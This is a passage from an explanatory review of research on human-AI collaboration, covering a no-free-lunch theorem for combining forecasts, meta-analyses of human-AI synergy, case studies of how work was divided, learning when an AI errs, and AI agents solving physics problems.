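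The researchers also tried to make the models err differently, for example by asking them to argue against the obvious view or to look for what others had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, the contrarian prompt on the social-science experiments, turned a positive correlation negative. It reduced the error of the combined forecast by about 6 per cent compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models specifically to complement people, because prompting is too unreliable.

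### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no sensible rule for combining the two opinions, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident, avoids these difficulties in every situation.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which each member states a probability and a fixed rule converts the two probabilities into an answer. Both members are calibrated, meaning that when one of them gives "yes" an 80 per cent chance, the answer is "yes" 80 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues show that unless the rule in effect always follows the same member, it will in some situations do worse than both.

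This invented example, built the same way as their proof, shows how that can happen. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient has an infection, and the rule is to treat if the average is above 50 per cent.

| Patients | Doctor | AI | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | Healthy |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Infected |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Infected |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 60% | Healthy |
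| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | Infected |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Infected |

Both are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80 per cent chance of infection, and 12 of them are infected. Each alone would misjudge five of the 34 patients, but averaging their estimates leads to six errors. The errors are on healthy patients, where one estimate of 80 per cent outweighs one of 40. An 80 per cent estimate is right on average but badly wrong whenever the other member's estimate is 40, and neither member can know that from their own record.

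The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated member that is completely certain. In the example, following the doctor except when the AI's estimate is 100 per cent leaves only three mistakes. The exception is less useful outside examples like this. The biology novices with AI, for instance, were often wrong even when they felt certain. It is much safer to rely on a proof checker such as Lean.

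Peng and colleagues show that calibrated confidence alone can't guarantee synergy, without claiming that synergy is impossible. They identify two things that can help. One is independent errors, which nobody can assume of a person and an AI. The other is knowledge of how the two behave together. Someone who had studied past patients would know that 80 and 40 together mean "healthy", and would get all 34 right.

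A person may also know something about the case that the probabilities leave out. The museum coordinator, for example, knew about the roadworks, which no rule based only on confidence could have taken into account. The theorem also assumes that the score counts right and wrong answers. If the score is instead the squared error of the probabilities, averaging never does worse than the less accurate member.

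### Pooled results

Two large syntheses show how often pairs achieve synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the figures, and repeat this as new studies appear. The same researchers compiled the earlier synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by hand from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. Both syntheses report effect sizes as Hedges' g, and this section gives the 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

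| Comparison | 2024 synthesis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 results | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 results |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 results | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 results |

Augmentation is therefore common, but synergy is absent on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the better member working alone outperformed the pair on average.

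The two syntheses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one generation of AI. They are much weaker evidence that the loss is growing. It looks larger in 2026, but the intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

The results behind the averages also vary widely. I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation among results comes from real differences rather than chance, was 97.7 per cent for synergy in 2024 and 93.8 per cent in 2026. The pair beat its better member in 140 of the 315 results from 2024 for decisions scored by accuracy. Someone deciding whether to use AI for a particular job learns little from an average over such different results.

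### Which pairs gained

In the 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the pair's success depended most on which member was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both members (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). People still improved more over their own solo performance when the AI was better (0.74, against 0.40 when the person was better), because a stronger AI could help them more.

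In one experiment in the 2024 synthesis, human-AI pairs beat their better member on one task but not on another, although the AI was equally accurate on both. Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

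The 2024 synthesis suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results for birds and hotel reviews fit that explanation. If errors were independent and people kept the answers on which they and the AI agreed, they settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly on birds, but only about 60 per cent on hotel reviews. The worked example suggests another reason, because the expert gained and the novice lost even though both were equally good at settling disagreements.

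The type of task also mattered. The 2024 estimate for synergy was −0.27 for decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, and +0.19 for creating something, such as a text or an image. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) reported that on many creative tasks the combination was often better than the best of people or AI alone. That claim is too confident, because the estimate for creative tasks rests on 34 results and its interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger than the evidence for a gain on creative tasks.

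AutoAnalysis found more synergy where the experimenters had divided the work between the person and the AI. The 2024 synthesis had only four such results, too few to tell whether dividing the work increased synergy.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations of the AI's answers made no difference to synergy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that most gave participants little chance to work out when the AI was reliable. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, and only ten papers included conditions where participants learned whether each answer was right.

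Synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31, when people got explanations but no such feedback. When they got both, it was +0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect this, because people learn from feedback which disagreements the AI tends to be right about. But no experiment in the set varied only feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues therefore treat the result as tentative.

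### How far to trust the averages

The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high. In both syntheses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. A standard correction that fills in apparently missing studies added none to the 2026 synthesis, so the size of any bias is unclear. The figures for synergy showed no significant sign of this bias. Removing eight unusual experiments from the 2026 synthesis reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

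The comparison with the better member is also slightly unfair to the pair. Researchers identify the better member from measured scores, and the higher score is, on average, partly due to luck. This could explain part of a small loss where the person and the AI are closely matched, but it could hardly explain the −0.54 where the AI outperformed the person.

A larger limitation is that few researchers test the AI alone. AutoAnalysis could calculate synergy for only 54 of its 451 experiments, and those may not be typical. It accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so most of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. It also pools speed, accuracy and quality, although in a hospital a faster answer doesn't make up for a wrong one.

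The automation could have introduced errors too. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from a different developer also checked samples, and agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. It found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it reviewed. These checks are reassuring but small, and two models can make the same mistake.

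### Why the averages can't settle the question of expert level

Neither synthesis compares pairs with an expert benchmark. The human baseline in these figures is usually the same kind of person working without AI, so a crowdworker with AI is compared with a crowdworker alone, and a doctor with a doctor.

The 2024 synthesis recorded whether participants were experts. Experts and non-experts improved about equally over working alone, by 0.67 and 0.63 respectively, and the estimate for synergy was −0.23 for both. But the two groups mostly did different tasks in different experiments, so the figures don't show how close the non-experts came to an expert's score.

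Whether a gain of 0.53 standard deviations would bring the average novice to expert level depends on how far experts in the field outscore novices. It would close a gap of half a standard deviation, but only about a quarter of a gap of two standard deviations.

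## How the work was divided in the cases, and which divisions paid

Pooled averages don't show who did what, so the table lists, for each of nine cases, who framed the problem, supplied the facts, produced the answer, checked it and made the final decision.

| Case | Framed the problem | Supplied the facts | Produced the answer | Checked it | Decided | Expert level reached? | AI alone better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
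| Chess amateurs, 2005 | Players, by shortlisting moves | Players, from databases and preparation | Players and engines | Players, by comparing engines | Players | Yes | No, among the engines entered |
| BCG consultants, coding | Researchers | Researchers | Mostly GPT-4 | Consultants, by running the program | Consultants | Not shown; close for those who could code | Not measured |
| IG staff, web articles | Researchers | Tool and staff | Tool, then staff edits | Staff | Staff | Yes in planning; in writing, marketers only | Not measured |
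| Biology novices, written questions | Benchmark authors | AI and the internet | Mostly AI | Novices, poorly | Novices | On three of four tests, with more time | Often |
| Biology novices, laboratory | Researchers | Novices and AI | AI and novices planned; novices did the handwork | The experiment itself | Novices | No expert group | Not possible |
| Public with a chatbot | Users | Users, often incompletely | Chatbot | Users | Users | No expert group | Yes |
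| Doctors with GPT-4 | Researchers | A written case | Doctors, with GPT-4 optional | Doctors | Doctors | Already qualified | Yes |
| Non-programmers, web pages | Researchers | Users, by describing each part | GPT-3 wrote code; users placed the parts | Users, by looking | Users | Yes, against programmers with the same AI | No, it could not do the task |
| Liam Price, Erdős problem | Erdős | The problem was complete as stated | GPT-5.4 Pro | Another chat, experts and Lean | Experts | Yes | About equal, in ten reruns |

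The person's part clearly improved on what the AI could do alone in only two rows, the chess and the web pages.

In seven of the nine cases, someone else had framed the problem for the person using the AI. This lets researchers give everyone the same task, but it leaves out much of what employers pay experts for. The museum director wanted to know why visitor numbers fell, and somebody had to turn that into a question about particular figures and dates. ChatGPT helped the BCG consultants least on the prediction task, where they had to do more of this framing themselves. So these cases may make non-experts with AI look closer to experts than they would be in an ordinary job.

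### Three roles for the person

People in these cases contributed mainly by passing on the AI's answer, giving the AI information it lacked, and catching its errors.

Price mostly passed on the AI's answer. So did the designer who gave an agent two prompts, the IG technologists who copied and pasted, and to a large extent the biology novices answering written questions. This takes little knowledge of the subject. The person has to ask the question clearly and get the AI's best answer, and can often copy a prompt that worked for someone else. The pair then does as well as the AI, so it reaches expert level whenever the AI does. The doctors with GPT-4 would have scored higher by passing on its answers, and so would the members of the public who left out the right illness after the chatbot had listed it.

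GPT-3 could not see the web pages the non-programmers were copying, so they had to look at the pages and describe them. The patients in the Oxford scenarios also had to supply information the AI lacked, but they found it much harder because they had to know that a headache's sudden onset was worth mentioning. How much a person must know for this role therefore depends on whether the relevant facts are obvious and whether the AI asks for them.

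Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, tested the value of such information directly. An AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and people who saw its estimate could also look at a photograph of the house. Together they did better than either alone. Hemmer and colleagues call this difference in what each can see an information asymmetry. They distinguish it from a capability asymmetry, in which both have the same facts but process them differently. In an experiment on classifying images, they found that a capability asymmetry also led to better results together than alone.

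Catching errors is the most demanding role. The chess amateurs could do it because they knew how each engine misjudged certain positions, and the IG marketers probably could because they knew what an article was for. The patent lawyers' redlining task tested only this role. A non-expert who lacks this knowledge needs another way to check the work, such as Lean for a proof or a mock-up to compare with a web page. The laboratory novices' only check was the experiment itself, which could reveal errors only after they had done the work.

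One person can do all three. The museum coordinator passed on most of an analysis, told the chatbot about the roadworks and rejected two bad drafts. The hard part is knowing when to accept an answer and when to question it, which depends on her knowledge of both the chatbot and museums.

### Shared mental models and transactive memory

Researchers who study human teams have two terms for this kind of knowledge. A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of the task, their roles and what will happen next. A surgeon and a nurse who share one can work quickly because the nurse has the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. Transactive memory is a group's knowledge of who knows what. On a hospital ward, nobody has to remember every drug interaction as long as everyone knows which pharmacist to ask.

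A team can include an expert and still fail to use what the expert knows. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that a team must also find out where its knowledge lies, recognise when it needs that knowledge, and apply it. The Oxford users had a chatbot that could identify the illness, but they didn't know which of its suggestions to believe.

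The most important thing to know about an AI is often where it goes wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this. Online workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a button that worked out the answer, but this earned them nothing. Accepting therefore paid only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

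In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and finally realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers generally got closer to the best possible choices as they played. They did worse when the objects had more features or when the rule for Marvin's errors was more complicated, for example when Marvin failed on two different combinations of features.

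Scattered errors were even harder for workers to learn. When Marvin was wrong 85 per cent of the time on objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the time on the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50 per cent. The pay may partly explain this. Even a worker who knew the rule would have gained only 1 cent on average by accepting advice on the other objects (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so pressing the button every time cost little. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

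Workers in the game learned the outcome of every choice, whereas someone using a chatbot at work may never find out which answers were wrong. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with the AI.

### Updates that upset what people have learned

A person's knowledge of an AI's errors can become outdated when the developer changes the system. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which an update made the AI more accurate but could make the team less accurate, because the new version failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

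Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 objects correctly and fails on the 20 small circles. A worker who has learned this checks the small circles herself, gets them all right, and accepts the other 80 answers, so the pair scores 100. After an update, the AI judges the small circles correctly but fails on ten large squares, which raises its own score to 90. If the worker carries on as before, she wastes time on the circles and accepts ten wrong answers about the squares, so the pair's score falls to 90 even though the AI has improved.

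Bansal and colleagues measure an update's "backward compatibility" by the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, that share is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. They suggest training new versions to avoid errors where users have learned to trust the old one.

An update that makes the AI much better can still be worth the disruption. If the new version were right on all 100 objects, the worker's old habits would only slow her down. But developers now release new models so often that users have to keep relearning the AI's weaknesses.

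### The jagged frontier

It is difficult to learn what chatbots do well because those tasks don't look easier than the ones they do badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in final form in March 2026, gave this unevenness its name. It reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 BCG consultants did their own kind of work, whereas consultants in the later trial attempted data science.

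On 18 realistic consulting tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work rated more than 40 per cent higher in quality. Those who began with below-average scores improved on them by 43 per cent, and the rest improved by 17 per cent. On another task, which the researchers chose because it lay outside what GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not.

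This is strong evidence that the same people can gain from AI on one task and lose on the next. It doesn't show how often they would lose in ordinary work, since the researchers chose the harmful task expecting GPT-4 to fail at it. AI can also do many more tasks well now than it could in 2023. But the consultants were working in their own field, and many still didn't notice when a task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

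The consultants divided the work in two ways. The Harvard Crimson (2023) quotes Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, as calling some of them "centaurs", who kept some parts of the job and gave others to the AI. Most were "cyborgs", who interacted with the AI constantly. Dividing the job in advance seems safer if the person knows which tasks the AI can do well. If she doesn't, constant interaction offers more chances to notice a mistake. The consultants chose their own style, so a difference in their results wouldn't show which works better.

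### A separate skill of working with AI

Some people may be better than others at working out what an AI knows. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Riedl and Weidmann analysed how 667 people did on reasoning problems with and without AI. Scores rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers call this synergy, but the gain is measured against people working alone, so it shows augmentation.

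People who were good at the problems alone still did best with AI, although weaker solvers gained more. But working well with AI was a distinct skill from working well alone. "Theory of mind", the ability to infer what someone else knows, believes or wants, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. People who were better at this could presumably tell what information the chatbot needed. The quality of the AI's replies also rose and fell with how much the same person considered its perspective during a conversation.

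*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that people also improved on problems that neither they nor the AI could solve alone, so they were doing more than passing on answers. The paper also reports that access to AI brought no benefit when theory of mind was zero, but the estimate was −0.07 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to rule out a substantial gain.

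Nobody can randomly assign theory of mind, so something related to it, such as patience or clear writing, may be the real cause. General cleverness is a less likely explanation, because it should also have raised people's scores when they worked alone. If the finding holds, an employer can't assume the person who does a job best alone will also do it best with AI. The finding also fits the chess amateurs, who played far better with engines than alone.

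### One person with AI against two people

If AI can supply knowledge that a person lacks, it might replace a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, and judges who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals.

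| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI therefore did at least about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15, but this could easily be due to chance. About 15 per cent of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, the highest share of any group, compared with 5.8 per cent of people working alone without AI. The lead of pairs with AI over pairs without it was again uncertain.

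When individuals worked without AI, researchers leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards marketable ones. With AI, this difference disappeared and both groups proposed a more even mixture, as if each person had consulted a colleague from the other group.

The trial provides little evidence about whether AI can make up for missing expertise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that people who rarely developed products, working alone with AI, gained about as much (0.32 standard deviations) as pairs that included someone who did so regularly (0.31). But the two kinds of employee scored almost the same when working alone without AI (−0.01 and +0.01), so regular experience of product development had not made people measurably better at this task.

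The researchers also looked at each stage of the work separately. Everyone wrote down five ideas, picked one and developed it. AI improved the ideas but not the choice among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while those with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Picking at random would have found the best one 20 per cent of the time. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better. They may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so the figures don't show that AI is bad at choosing.

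People who selected from ideas the AI produced chose less well than people who had thought of the ideas themselves, though this division of work is sensible in principle. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the people using AI may have absorbed its ideas less deeply, or that its tendency to agree with them may have weakened their judgement.

### Teammate or tool

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can act as a "cybernetic teammate". It improved individuals' work about as much as a colleague did and broadened their ideas in the same way. People who used it also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety. The researchers roughly estimate that about 60 per cent of the gain for individuals came from AI doing what a human colleague would otherwise have done. They base this on AI adding 0.37 to the work of individuals but only about 0.15 to the work of pairs.

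That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because different kinds of help can overlap. A spellchecker adds less to a report that a colleague has already read, but that doesn't make it a teammate. Many participants also kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, which is consistent with using the AI as a writing tool. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell how much the people added.

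Wiles and colleagues compared ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which is very different from a teammate because it has no part in deciding where the wearer goes. Seeing AI as a tool also fits how responsibility works, since a patent lawyer, not her software, answers for her filings. A human colleague would normally know what she had worked on last week and object if she were about to make a mistake. Dell'Acqua and colleagues themselves note that human teammates bring friction and dissent, while AI tends to affirm.

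Some evidence supports the teammate view in a limited sense. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, groups tried to guess a hidden word while seeing the best guess so far. Mixed groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI. The people changed their strategies in mixed groups, and so did the AI agents, which a calculator would not do. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which team performance fell when an AI replaced a person, even though the AI was better at the task than that person, apparently because trust and coordination suffered.

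Whether people call AI a tool or a teammate matters mainly because it affects how they behave. Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that users do better if they consider what the AI knows, as they would with a colleague. But someone who thinks of AI as a colleague may also expect it to say when it is unsure, and may trust it for the wrong reasons, like the Oxford participant who was swayed because the AI seemed confident. It may be better to think of AI as a teammate when asking it for help, but it is safer to think of it as a tool when checking its answers.

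### When AI alone outperforms the experts

All three of the person's roles shrink as AI improves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, contributed by specialists. The researchers estimate that a world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with internet access, solved 49 of the 50 for an average of under $3 each.

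GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed on several more problems. When the researchers went back to the specialists who had written them, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's answers were right. On those problems, the AI working alone did better than the specialists. No group of physicists attempted the whole set, so there is no expert score to compare with.

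A person who only passed on GPT-6 Astra's answers would have performed at expert level in fields that no single physicist masters. The person would also have had little information to add, since the model solved 46 problems without internet access, many of which depend on formulas from the research literature. Few people could have caught its errors. With internet access it made only one, on a loosely worded problem that no other model solved either. Anyone relying on the specialists' solutions would at first have rejected several right answers.

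Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. On one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems with internet access and GLM solved 21. Chandra and colleagues believe feedback from a physicist would substantially improve even the weakest model's score, though they didn't test this.

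With the strongest models, the person's useful work moves to framing the problem, which someone else had already done in most of the nine cases. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to build theories, ask good questions about them and turn those questions into calculations before there are problems like these 50 to solve. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also thinks human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are both important and solvable. These are informed opinions, and neither paper measures the difference.

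Choosing the question may also matter less when an attempt costs $3. A physicist could have an agent try a long list of calculations, as OpenAI did with mathematics problems, but would still need to write the list and decide which results to pursue. Both tasks are hard for a newcomer, and the usual way of learning to do them is disappearing. Supervisors used to give beginners problems like some of these as first research projects, but Chandra and colleagues now consider them suitable only as exercises.
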